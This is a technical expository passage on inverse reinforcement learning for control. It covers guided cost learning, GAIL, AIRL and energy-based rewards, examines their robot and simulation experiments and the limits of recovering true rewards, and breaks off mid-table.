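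The penalties also affect which of the compatible costs the algorithm returns. Suppose the expert's true cost is 10 at every step until the plate is in the rack and 0 afterwards. Over five steps, this might give 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, which has a smoothness penalty of 100. The sequence 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 has no penalty. If shaping makes both costs fit the demonstrations equally well, the algorithm will return the second. This cost is sensible for training a controller because it measures progress, but it differs from the expert's cost.

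### The simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues first compared the method with the two older sampling methods, relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, on three tasks in MuJoCo. They extended both to neural network costs. The demonstrations came from policies trained on a known cost.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Demonstrations | What varied between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving round obstacles in a plane | 4 | 40 | Starting position |
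| Reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm | 10 | 20 | Starting joint angles |
| Inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm | 26 | 20 | Position of the hole, within a 10 cm square |

The peg task requires precision, and the arm must handle contact between the peg and the table. The true cost was w d² + v log(d² + α), where d is the peg's distance from its target position and w, v and α are constants. The logarithmic term keeps the cost sensitive to errors of a few millimetres.

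Guided cost learning could generally learn harder tasks than the older methods. More samples mostly didn't help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same fixed distribution. On the reaching and peg tasks, Finn and colleagues removed each regulariser in turn, starting from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. The smoothness penalty improved the results in all four settings, and the falling-cost penalty improved them in three. Without the smoothness penalty, the arm failed to get the peg into the hole.

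The score in these experiments was the final distance from the target. It measures how well the controller did the task, not how close the learned cost was to the true cost, which the experimenters knew. The older methods were also at a disadvantage because they don't produce a controller. Each needed a new one trained on its finished cost, whereas guided cost learning trains a controller while it learns the cost. The simulations are good evidence that guided cost learning can imitate behavior in a difficult setting, but they don't separate the quality of the learned cost from the effect of the controller's training.

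### A plate and fifteen almonds

The robot experiments do separate the two. They used one seven-joint arm of the PR2, a two-armed research robot, and set its torques 20 times a second for five seconds. People gave the demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand.

In the first task, the arm had to lower a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. The 20 demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the algorithm then ran at a tenth position among them. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up in the right slot unbroken. Gentle placement is hard to specify as a cost, and one that Finn and colleagues wrote by hand produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked a plate.

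In the second task, the arm had to pour almonds from one cup into another. The target cup was at different places within a 28 × 13 cm area across the 30 demonstrations. The state didn't include the cup's position, so that information had to come from visual features, which a separate network had learned from 3,000 unlabelled camera images. An attempt to learn a cost function directly from pixels failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

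For each task, the experimenters tested the controller trained alongside the cost. They also froze the neural cost and trained new controllers on it.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained with the cost | New controller on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, no network | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

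The last row applies the same squared formula directly to the input, without learned features. Its failure shows that this pouring task needed a more flexible cost.

The paper labels all these figures success rates, but its appendix defines the pouring score as the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the second cup after being poured from the first. The controller trained with the cost delivered about 13 almonds on average, and the new controller about 5. The 34% could mean that a third of the pours were perfect and the rest delivered almost nothing, or that every pour delivered about a third of the almonds. The published table gives neither the number of trials nor the spread, and the averages cover only two positions of the target cup.

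The plate result is evidence that a learned cost can be reused. New controllers trained on the frozen cost succeeded at different target positions. This falls between a retraining test and a transfer test, because the target moves but the arm and its dynamics stay the same. However, the input to this cost was the gripper's position and speed *relative to the target*, so the whole cost moved with the slot. In the almond task, information about the cup's position had to come from the camera features. This may explain part of the difference between 100% and 34%, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

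Relative entropy IRL's 10% comes from a controller trained on a finished cost, so it should be compared with guided cost learning's 34%, not its 84.7%. Guided cost learning still learned better costs than the older method, with 34% against 10% for the almonds and 100% against 0% for the plate, even though its pouring cost was poor.

The method was also fast enough to use on a real robot. Learning the cost function for the plate task took 90 five-second trials, or about seven and a half minutes of movement.

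### Why the cost is only local

Discussing their pouring result, Finn and colleagues write that the learned costs for complex robot skills tend to explain the demonstrations "only locally", which makes it difficult to train a new controller from scratch in new conditions. None of the earlier sampling methods in their comparison learned a good global cost for these tasks either. They suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

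The importance weights explain much of this. Suppose a clumsy movement from an early round now has a cost 10 higher than the best samples. If its density is similar to theirs, its weight is about 1/22,000 of theirs, so the next update hardly changes its cost. The early samples stay in the training set, but once their cost is high enough, the likelihood has almost no influence on whether the cost around them slopes down towards the cup or away from it. A new controller that starts there has to follow this slope.

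The original controller didn't have this problem. Whenever it drifted into wrong movements that had a low cost, the next update raised their cost, and the controller moved away from them. It learned from a sequence of costs, each adjusted to its behavior at the time, while the new controller learns from only the last one.

When the target cup moved to a new position, rerunning the whole algorithm usually worked better than reusing the old cost. Finn and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the variation in the task, and that samples from a new position help the algorithm identify which differences matter. They propose training at many positions in succession until there is enough data for a global cost. Until then, each new position needs its own trials on the robot, which numbered 75 for one cup position and 130 for the other.

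A cost that is valid only locally is hard to detect from the algorithm's own samples. *rePIRL* (2026), which uses the same approach to learn rewards for a language model's reasoning, observes that the importance weights approach 1 as the policy improves. This should happen when the sampler matches the reward, but it can also happen when the sampler has missed a region with even lower cost. If the controller perfectly matches the low-cost region it visits, every sample has the same weight, as it would under ideal sampling. The Laplace approximation can miss a second peak in the same way.

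The type of controller makes this more likely. Its action at each time step is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, so under the fitted linear dynamics its trajectories cluster around a single path. If there are two good ways round an obstacle, one controller will normally cover only one.

### The point-mass check

Finn and colleagues describe one experiment as a check that the method recovers the true cost in simple cases where exact recovery is possible, but they measured the result by comparing trajectories rather than costs. They generated 40 demonstrations from four known distributions, in each of which a point mass travels to the origin from a different start. They then measured the KL divergence between the distribution of trajectories the method produced and the true distribution. This divergence is 0 when the two are identical.

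Summed over 100 time steps, the divergence was 230.66 (about 2.3 per step) when the algorithm used the true densities of the demonstrations, and 272.71 (about 2.7 per step) when it estimated them by fitting a Gaussian. By comparison, two one-dimensional normal distributions with equal spread have a divergence of 2.3 when their centres are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. The paper describes the first result as very close to the true distribution, which seems generous, although the difference can be spread over the point mass's several coordinates.

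The check is more convincing as a test of the algorithm's parts. Without importance weights, the trajectories had roughly the right average but varied far too much, which is a good reason to keep the weights, although some earlier work had recommended dropping them. Removing the entropy term left the average right but eliminated all variation. The small difference between 230.66 and 272.71 also suggests that guessing the demonstrator's density does little harm here, but the demonstrations came from Gaussian distributions, which is what the guess assumes.

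Even a divergence of 0 would not have shown that the cost was right, since the three quadratic rewards for the cart on a track would all have scored 0 on this test. The point-mass experiment compares trajectory distributions under one set of dynamics, so it supports the claim that the method imitates well in a simple case. To show that the cost was right, the experimenters would have had to compare the learned and true costs directly, allowing for shaping, or change the dynamics and train again.

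### What later work credits it with

Most later descriptions of guided cost learning concern how well it scales, and they are fair. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, apart from their own, it was the only IRL algorithm they knew of that scaled to high-dimensional tasks with unknown dynamics. They also criticised it for needing "domain-specific regularization" and for working inefficiently with whole trajectories. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) credits it with learning neural network rewards without explicitly computing the normalising constant, but adds that complex, high-dimensional problems remain challenging for maximum entropy IRL.

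The original paper claims only that its regularisers mitigate the non-uniqueness of the cost function, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) presents the method as a way to solve it. Finn's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still list the ambiguity of the problem and the difficulty of evaluating a learned reward among the main challenges of the field.

A follow-up from the same group gives another reason not to treat a successful policy as evidence of the true reward. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in easy settings where the reward was available, and used its trajectories as demonstrations. They then ran guided cost learning in harder settings without access to the reward. For comparison, an "oracle" policy trained with the true reward in all settings. These are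 the success rates over a wide range of settings:

| Task | Policy from the easy settings | Guided cost learning | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot and a taller obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-joint arm with a wider range of masses | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Two-joint arm with camera images and more target positions | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah jumping a higher wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

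On the first two tasks, policies trained with the learned reward did better than policies trained with the true one. Finn, Yu and colleagues attribute this to shaping: a reward that measures progress can be easier to learn from than the real objective, especially with few trials. If so, the learned reward was useful partly because it differed from the true reward. But the policies trained with the true reward also had fewer trials, 250 against 550 on the obstacle task and 300 against 1,100 on the two-joint arm, which may account for some of the gap. As with the almonds, the policies using the learned reward had trained alongside it, in the settings where it was still changing.

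## Classifiers used as reward functions

Each update in guided cost learning lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the controller's own trajectories. Training a classifier to tell the two apart has much the same effect, and many later methods learn their reward this way. The set-up comes from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 for generating images. A GAN has a *discriminator*, which learns to estimate the probability that an image is real, and a generator, which learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

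In imitation, the policy replaces the generator and the demonstrations replace the real images. The discriminator's output D estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, and the policy's reward rises with D. If the expert does something three times as often as the policy, the best possible output is 3/4. In general, with equal amounts of data from both,

D* = p_E / (p_E + π)

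where p_E and π are the probabilities of that behaviour under the expert and the policy.

### Guided cost learning as a contest

Finn and colleagues showed that, with one change to the discriminator, this contest performs maximum entropy IRL. An ordinary discriminator has to learn both p_E and π from samples. In control, the policy's probabilities are known, so only the expert's need to be learned. For a whole trajectory τ, let π(τ) be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions, assuming deterministic dynamics and a fixed start. The discriminator becomes

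D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)), with f(τ) = R(τ; θ) − log Z

Z is now a single adjustable number, trained along with the reward weights θ. The discriminator minimises the usual classification loss:

L = −E_expert[log D(τ)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(τ))]

Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇L = −E_expert[(1 − D)∇R] + E_policy[D∇R]

= −E_expert[∇R] + (E_expert[D∇R] + E_policy[D∇R])

The first term is the expert's average, as in the maximum entropy gradient. The bracket is an average of ∇R over the expert's and the policy's trajectories pooled together, each weighted by D. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives E_expert[D] + E_policy[D] = 1, so the weights total one. Each weight is also the model's density, exp(R)/Z, divided by an estimate of the pooled density, exp(f) + π. These are importance weights, so the bracket estimates E_model[∇R] and

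∇L ≈ −(E_expert[∇R] − E_model[∇R])

Minimising the discriminator's loss therefore raises the likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. If the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), that reward equals R(τ) − log Z − log π(τ). Averaged over the policy's trajectories, this is the expected return plus the policy's entropy, minus the constant log Z. The sampler in guided cost learning maximises the same objective.

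The estimated pooled density uses the current model in place of the expert's unknown density, whereas the robot experiments used a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations. So the importance weights are accurate only once the model matches the expert. The equivalence also means that the limits of guided cost learning apply here. The loss doesn't constrain the reward in regions that neither the expert nor the policy visits, and it can't distinguish a reward from a shaped copy.

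Classifying whole trajectories also causes a practical problem. The log-odds of the discriminator's output D add up over the steps, so an average mismatch of 0.01 per step becomes 10 over a 1,000-step episode, and D reaches 0.99995. The discriminator can then learn almost nothing more from that trajectory. Adversarial IRL applies the same formula to single steps instead.

### GAIL

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) observed that researchers often judge IRL by the policy it leads to, and asked why anyone should then take the trouble to learn a cost function.

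GAIL rests on a theorem about the *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state–action pair. Learning a cost by maximum causal entropy IRL and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as directly minimising the difference between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, plus a term that favours high entropy. The penalty that IRL places on cost functions determines how that difference is measured. With no penalty, the two occupancy measures match exactly, and the costs are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. A method that matches the measures directly does not need to find these costs.

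Exact matching is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, because it forbids every state–action pair that the expert didn't happen to record. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty under which the difference becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Up to a constant, this equals the best score that any discriminator can achieve at telling the expert's pairs from the policy's. GAIL estimates it by training an ordinary discriminator on single state–action pairs, without π in the formula. It alternates between a gradient step on the discriminator and a cautious policy update on the reward −log(1 − D). (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, which reverses the formulas.)

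Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state–action pairs each. On the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher, GAIL almost always achieved at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On Humanoid, a three-dimensional walking figure, it matched the expert every time, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. All of these scores are true returns of the policy trained alongside the discriminator, so they are evidence that GAIL can imitate the expert, but not that the discriminator recovered the true reward.

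### One half everywhere

If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, p_E = π and the best discriminator outputs ½ for everything either of them does. The 2017 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as GAIL's equilibrium. The reward −log(1 − D) is then about 0.69 at every step, regardless of the task.

The following example compares an ordinary discriminator with the one that includes π, assuming both are perfectly trained. There are only two possible trajectories, A and B, and the expert follows A 80% of the time.

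| | Policy follows A 50% of the time | Policy follows A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| D for A | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| D for B | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds of D for A, B | 0.47, −0.92 | 0, 0 |
| f for A, B | −0.22, −1.61 | −0.22, −1.61 |

Both discriminators give the same D, but in the second, f is the log-odds of D plus log π, and this sum always equals the log of the expert's probability. The gap in f therefore stays at log 4, the correct difference in return, even after D becomes constant. Finn and colleagues accordingly write that GAIL's cost stays implicit in its discriminator and "cannot be recovered". One could add log π(a | s) back to the log-odds of a finished GAIL discriminator, but at equilibrium the log-odds are zero, so the sum is just the log-probability reward, log π(a | s), which contains no information beyond the policy.

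The result changes slightly if GAIL also rewards entropy. A constant D would then push the policy towards random actions, so D must still slightly favour the expert's behaviour. In the two-trajectory example, with the entropy weight of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon tried on Reacher, the discriminator's outputs for A and B would differ by about 0.0007. In theory the reward could be recovered from this difference, but the error of any real network would be much larger. Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on the other tasks.

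*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that, at the optimum, the policy's occupancy measure matches the expert's but the discriminator does not recover the expert's reward. The argument determines the discriminator's output D only in states that the expert or the policy visits. In other states the frozen discriminator can output anything, and a new policy would begin training there.

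### A signal that follows the policy

GAIL succeeds on Humanoid despite a constant final reward because the policy trains on a sequence of discriminators rather than on the final one alone. Each discriminator compares the expert with the policy at that point in training.

Suppose the Walker expert drags a foot in 2% of its steps, and a new policy drags it in 50%. The table shows the log-odds reward from an optimal discriminator whose only input is whether the foot drags.

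| Policy's share of dragged steps | D for a dragged step | Reward for a dragged step | Reward for a clean step | Penalty for dragging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| 20% | 0.09 | −2.30 | 0.20 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 0.29 | −0.92 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.01 | −0.70 |

The penalty shrinks as the policy improves and disappears when the policy matches the expert. If the policy drags its foot less often than the expert, dragging earns a bonus. This is useful for imitation because the signal always pushes the policy back towards the expert's 2%. But the signal misrepresents what the expert wants in every row except the first. Training a new policy on the fourth row's reward would give it no incentive to lift its feet.

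In the first row, the policy was choosing evenly, so log π is constant and the log-odds differ from f only by a constant. If each step is a separate choice, a maximum entropy learner trained on that row alone would drag its foot in 2% of steps, since exp(3.89) is about 49, the ratio of 98% to 2%. But early in training, real discriminators are trained on clumsy, scattered behaviour and are far from perfect, so stopping early is not a reliable way to get a reward.

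Comparing the expert with a mixture of old and new policies preserves more of the penalty. Averaged over the first four rows, the policy drags its foot in 19% of steps, and the penalty is 2.5 even though the latest policy makes no excess errors. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) trains its discriminator on such a mixture, the stored experience of all earlier policies, mainly so that the robot needs fewer trials. The penalty then depends on the training history, so it still isn't a fixed property of the task.

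The changing reward signal can also harm the policy. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) point out that a discriminator that becomes too accurate gives nearly the same low output for everything the policy does, so the reward no longer indicates how to improve. In their stylised walking task, a policy trained against a discriminator learned to walk, but its performance fluctuated substantially throughout training.

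A discriminator may not work as a reward even when its output reflects part of the true reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated table game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball. Training was numerically stable, with the discriminator right 55–60% of the time, but the policy played poorly. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, and distance to the ball was a term in the expert's reward. The paper cautions that the discriminator may have distinguished the expert from the learned policy by the size of their actions alone, and it does not present the result as a fundamental limit of GAIL.

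### The sign of the reward

The formula that turns D into a reward can matter as much as D itself. Three are common:

| Reward | Sign | Value at D = ½ | Effect if episodes can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 | Favours staying alive |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | Favours ending the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Depends on D |

The bias arises because most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. Ending the episode is therefore worse than any possible step if the reward is always positive, and better if it is always negative.

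In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. From state 2 it can also go back to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal, but the policy goes back once before finishing. A perfect discriminator outputs ½ for the move from 1 to 2, ⅔ for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice. The expert's route has the higher return only if the discount is below about 0.73. At 0.99, the reward therefore favors the detour, even though the discriminator correctly outputs 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes.

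They found the same failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward, 600 human demonstrations weren't enough to learn the expert's behaviour.

On Hopper the same bias helps, so a fixed positive reward is enough to produce behaviour that seems competent. When Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, the policy earned a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behaviour cloning's. An IRL result on Hopper should therefore be compared with this score as well as with a random policy's.

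The bias can't explain all of GAIL's success. On HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, every gait earns the same return under a constant reward, so a policy that runs well there must have learned from the demonstrations.

If the reward is always negative, a policy may instead learn to fall over early to avoid further penalties. The log-odds reward can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy behaviour from the expert's. Nearly every reward is then negative, so the policy again learns to end the episode.

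Kostrikov and colleagues have the discriminator score the end of an episode too. They add an artificial state that the agent enters after an episode ends and never leaves, and learn its reward like any other state's. At a discount of 0.99, a reward of −0.1 per step in that state makes ending the episode worth −9.9. With this change, their method quickly learned both robot-arm tasks. Adding the state removes the bias that the experimenter's formula introduced, but the learned reward still changes with the policy.

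### Two video games

When states are images, a discriminator has many more ways to tell the expert from the policy. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which applied GAIL to agents that see and use language, explains that the discriminator can memorise the colour of a patch of pixels in one demonstration and ignore what the demonstrator was doing. Randomly cropping, rotating and shearing the images makes this memorisation harder.

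Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tried to scale adversarial IRL to image inputs. An Atari state consists of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for Humanoid. Atari actions are discrete, so this isn't continuous control, but a robot that learns from a camera also has high-dimensional inputs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train experts on the true game score, then gave the algorithm eight trajectories from each expert.

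They tested two games. In Catcher, a paddle earns 1 for each falling block it catches and loses 1 for each it misses. Enduro is an Atari racing game with curves, other cars, and colours that change over time. The baseline replaced the networks in adversarial IRL with ones suited to images. It scored some points in Catcher but never beat random play in Atari games. Tucker and colleagues then made three changes:

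- They trained the discriminator on trajectories from several recent policies, because the usual 1,024 steps were too few and it overfitted.
- They rescaled the rewards after each discriminator update to keep the mean and spread constant.
- They trained a separate network to compress each frame into a few numbers, and gave these to the reward network instead of the pixels. Standard compression sometimes lost the ball, so they designed a version that assigns each pixel to one of a few types of object.

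In a game that can end early, the second change alters how much staying alive is worth, which brings back the sign bias.

In Catcher, the best versions came close to the expert, though results varied widely between runs. Most of the improvement came from the larger dataset, and compression made no difference. In Enduro, the baseline scored zero, the same as random play. The versions with more data scored some points, but the expert scored over 400. They learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The same reinforcement learning algorithm had produced the expert using the true score, so the learned reward probably caused the shortfall.

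Tucker and colleagues also measured overfitting by testing the discriminator on new trajectories from the same expert. At equilibrium it should misclassify half of them, and a higher error rate means it has memorised the particular demonstrations. More data drastically lowered this rate in both games. In Enduro, compression lowered it even further, but the amount of data had a larger effect on the score, so overfitting was only part of the problem.

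They conclude that the framework can learn appropriate reward functions. Their experiments don't establish this even for Catcher, because every score comes from a policy trained alongside the reward.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, cite the study by Tucker and colleagues as showing that GAN-based IRL fails to scale to tasks such as Atari, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. This is a fair summary of the Enduro results. But Enduro is the only Atari game for which the original paper reports scores in any detail, so the study is weak evidence for a general claim about scaling. Tucker and colleagues present their work as partial progress held back by unstable training.

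### What GAIL set out to do

A defender of GAIL can reply that most of this criticism does not apply, because Ho and Ermon's stated goal was to learn a policy, and they designed the method to avoid learning a cost function for its own sake. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that they propose to bypass the IRL step and provide no analysis of the learned reward. By the standard of that goal, a discriminator that ends up at ½ is a success.

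The reply is right about the original paper, but later descriptions can mislead. Diwan and colleagues, for example, introduce IRL as recovering a reward signal from demonstrations and then list GAIL among the adversarial methods with good results at this. A reader could easily take GAIL's scores on Humanoid as evidence that it recovered Humanoid's reward.

### Energies learned before the policy

A reward signal stays fixed during policy training if it is learned beforehand. Diwan and colleagues do this without a discriminator, using an *energy function*, a network that scores how close a movement is to the expert's data. They add random noise to the expert's state transitions, at 50 levels from very large to almost none, and train the network so that its gradient points from each noisy transition back towards the original. The score then rises smoothly towards the expert's data from some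 distance away, so a policy can be trained to follow it.

The NEAR paper compares its method with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL, on a simulated humanoid learning from motion-capture recordings. The table gives the average difference in pose from the recordings, over five runs each.

| Movement | Recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
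| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR did about as well when there were many recordings but clearly worse with only one, because one recording is too little to estimate where the expert's data lie. NEAR usually matched the smoothness of the expert's movements more closely.

NEAR's reward did change during training, however. NEAR switches to a less noisy version of the energy as the policy improves and back again if the policy gets worse, and Diwan and colleagues found that rewards often dropped at these switches. When they kept one noise level throughout, walking and running were as good as before, but the error on the crane pose rose from 0.94 to 1.38. Even then, the reward wasn't fixed, because it was measured relative to its own recent average.

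The walking and running results still come closer to a retraining test than anything in the GAIL experiments, because a policy was trained from scratch on an energy function that had finished training. But the experiments measured success by similarity to the recordings, since nobody knows what reward a person doing a spin kick is maximising. An energy function also scores resemblance to the expert. If it were trained on a driver who spends a third of every journey at red lights, it would assign waiting there a low energy and hence a high reward, even though no driver wants to wait.

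*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) distinguishes between using an energy in imitation to choose actions directly and using it as a surrogate reward for reinforcement learning. Only a surrogate reward could pass a retraining test. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes an energy learned by maximum entropy IRL as transferable to new dynamics. The rover with crossed wires is a counterexample, since its log-probability reward fits the expert perfectly but then sends the rover into the Shade.

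## Rewards meant to survive a change of dynamics

When training ends, GAIL's discriminator outputs one half everywhere, but a discriminator whose formula includes the policy's probabilities still has an informative score f. That score may be useless in a new environment. For single steps, the ideal f is the log-probability of the expert's action, the same reward that left the rover in the Shade after its wires crossed. In 2017, Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to split f into a reward for the task and a shaping term that absorbs the effects of the dynamics.

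### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Any shaped copy of the true reward is disentangled if the set contains only the training dynamics. If the set contains all possible dynamics, a disentangled reward passes every transfer test that changes only the dynamics.

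They give a three-state example. From state S, button a leads to A and button b leads to B. From A or B, the only move is back to S. The true reward is 1 for a step that begins in A, −1 for one that begins in B, and 0 in S. Shaping can move these payments to the step before:

| | Button a in S | Button b in S | Leaving A | Leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

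Over ten moves from S without discounting, always pressing a scores 5 under either reward, and always pressing b scores −5. Swapping the buttons makes a lead to B, but the shaped reward still gives 1 for pressing a. A new learner trained on the shaped reward therefore always presses a, which scores 5 under that reward but −5 under the true one.

The shaping causes harm only because it is written as a function of the state and action, so each button keeps the reward for its old destination. If the reward were instead 1 for *arriving* in A and −1 for arriving in B, the learner would switch to b. Shaping that depends on the actual next state preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics.

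One of the paper's theorems is therefore too strong. Fu and colleagues state that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend on the state alone, but the true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is a counterexample. Their proof rules out only rewards like the one in the table. Restricting the reward to the state is still a simple way to avoid such rewards.

### How AIRL splits the score

AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps:

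D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), as with whole trajectories. Here it equals f − log π(a | s), so the policy is trained as in maximum entropy reinforcement learning with reward f.

Under the maximum entropy model, an unrestricted f recovers the log-probability of each action, which equals the action's *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s). Fu and colleagues describe this as a heavily entangled reward, because its value for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do under the training dynamics.

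Their solution is to restrict the form of f:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward and h is a shaping function, each with its own parameters. Training fits both together, but only g is meant for use in a new environment.

The rover shows how this works. Its expert's log-probabilities are −0.22 for the button that leads to the Sun and −1.61 for the other, from either place. In the Shade, the only part of f that differs between the two buttons is γh(s′). So 0.9[h(Sun) − h(Shade)] must equal 1.39, which makes h higher by 1.54 in the Sun. Pressing Hold in the Shade and pressing Go in the Sun both lead to the Shade and both have a score of −1.61, which gives

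g(Shade) − h(Shade) = g(Sun) − h(Sun)

So g is 1.54 higher in the Sun, as the true reward is. A learner trained on g after the wires cross will switch buttons.

### The recovery theorem

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the expert's value function plus a constant, under four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
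- All states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
- Training reaches the optimum, so that f equals the advantage on every possible transition.

The theorem also takes over the maximum entropy model of the expert. Its proof is short. At the optimum,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Rearranging gives

[g(s) − r(s)] + [V(s) − h(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

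The left-hand side doesn't depend on the next state, so V − h must have the same value at every state reachable from s in one step. Chains of links extend this equality to all states, so V − h equals a constant c everywhere, and g − r equals −(1 − γ)c, which is also constant.

The fourth condition is hard to meet in continuous control, because the loss doesn't constrain f on transitions that neither the expert nor the policy makes. A robot with altered legs will probably need to make some of those transitions.

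### Linked states and moving bodies

Fu and colleagues state that all their test environments satisfy the linking condition, but they don't demonstrate this, and their own three-state example fails the condition. S can reach both A and B, which links A and B, but no state can reach both S and one of the others. As a result, with a discount of 0.9, rewards of 10 in S, −8 in A and −10 in B fit the expert's behavior exactly as well as rewards of 0, 1 and −1. If a new environment lets the agent wait in S, a learner with the first set of rewards waits there forever. Adding a waiting move to every state before training would have ruled these rewards out, and Fu and colleagues suggest this remedy for environments in which every state can eventually reach every other.

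Objects with momentum have a similar problem. Take the cart on a rail, with position x and speed u, whose next position is x + hu whatever the motor does (h is now the length of a time step). All the states it can reach in one step share the same position, so no chain of links ever connects two different positions. For any function w of position, a state-only reward can include

γw(x + hu) − w(x)

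without any effect on the expert's behaviour. With w(x) = 10x, a time step of 0.05 and a discount of 0.99, this adds 0.495u − 0.1x to the reward. The learned reward then pays the cart for moving right, even if the true reward ignores speed. On the original rail, the penalty for being further right cancels the payment. If the wheels slip and the cart covers only half the distance, about 0.25u of the payment is left over at each step, and a new policy has a reason to roll right.

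The same thing happens in any linear system with fewer independent actions than state variables, because the actions push the next state in the same few directions whatever the current state. Walker is not linear, and its six torques push in different directions in different poses, so chains of links might connect all its states, but that would need checking. Even if they do, an algorithm has to estimate h along these chains from finite data, and errors can build up.

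### Random problems with 16 states

The cleanest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. The test used tables instead of neural networks and computed the policy with an exact planning method, so optimisation and coverage caused few problems.

AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but it recovered a shaped advantage function when the reward could also depend on the action. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition dynamics and computed a new policy for each reward. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, whereas the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

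This supports equality, the strongest of the five claims. The result may even go beyond what the theorem proves. If the transitions were random, as the description suggests, the ideal f is log π(a | s) for every next state s′, but g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) changes with s′. The paper treats f as a one-sample estimate of the advantage in such cases and doesn't prove that g is still correct. It shows the match between the rewards in a picture but doesn't measure the error.

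### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Two further experiments tested transfer in MuJoCo. The first used PointMaze, with the gap in the wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, an ant learned to run forwards, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. They froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the altered environment. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with the complete figures from Fu and colleagues:

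| Method | Reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
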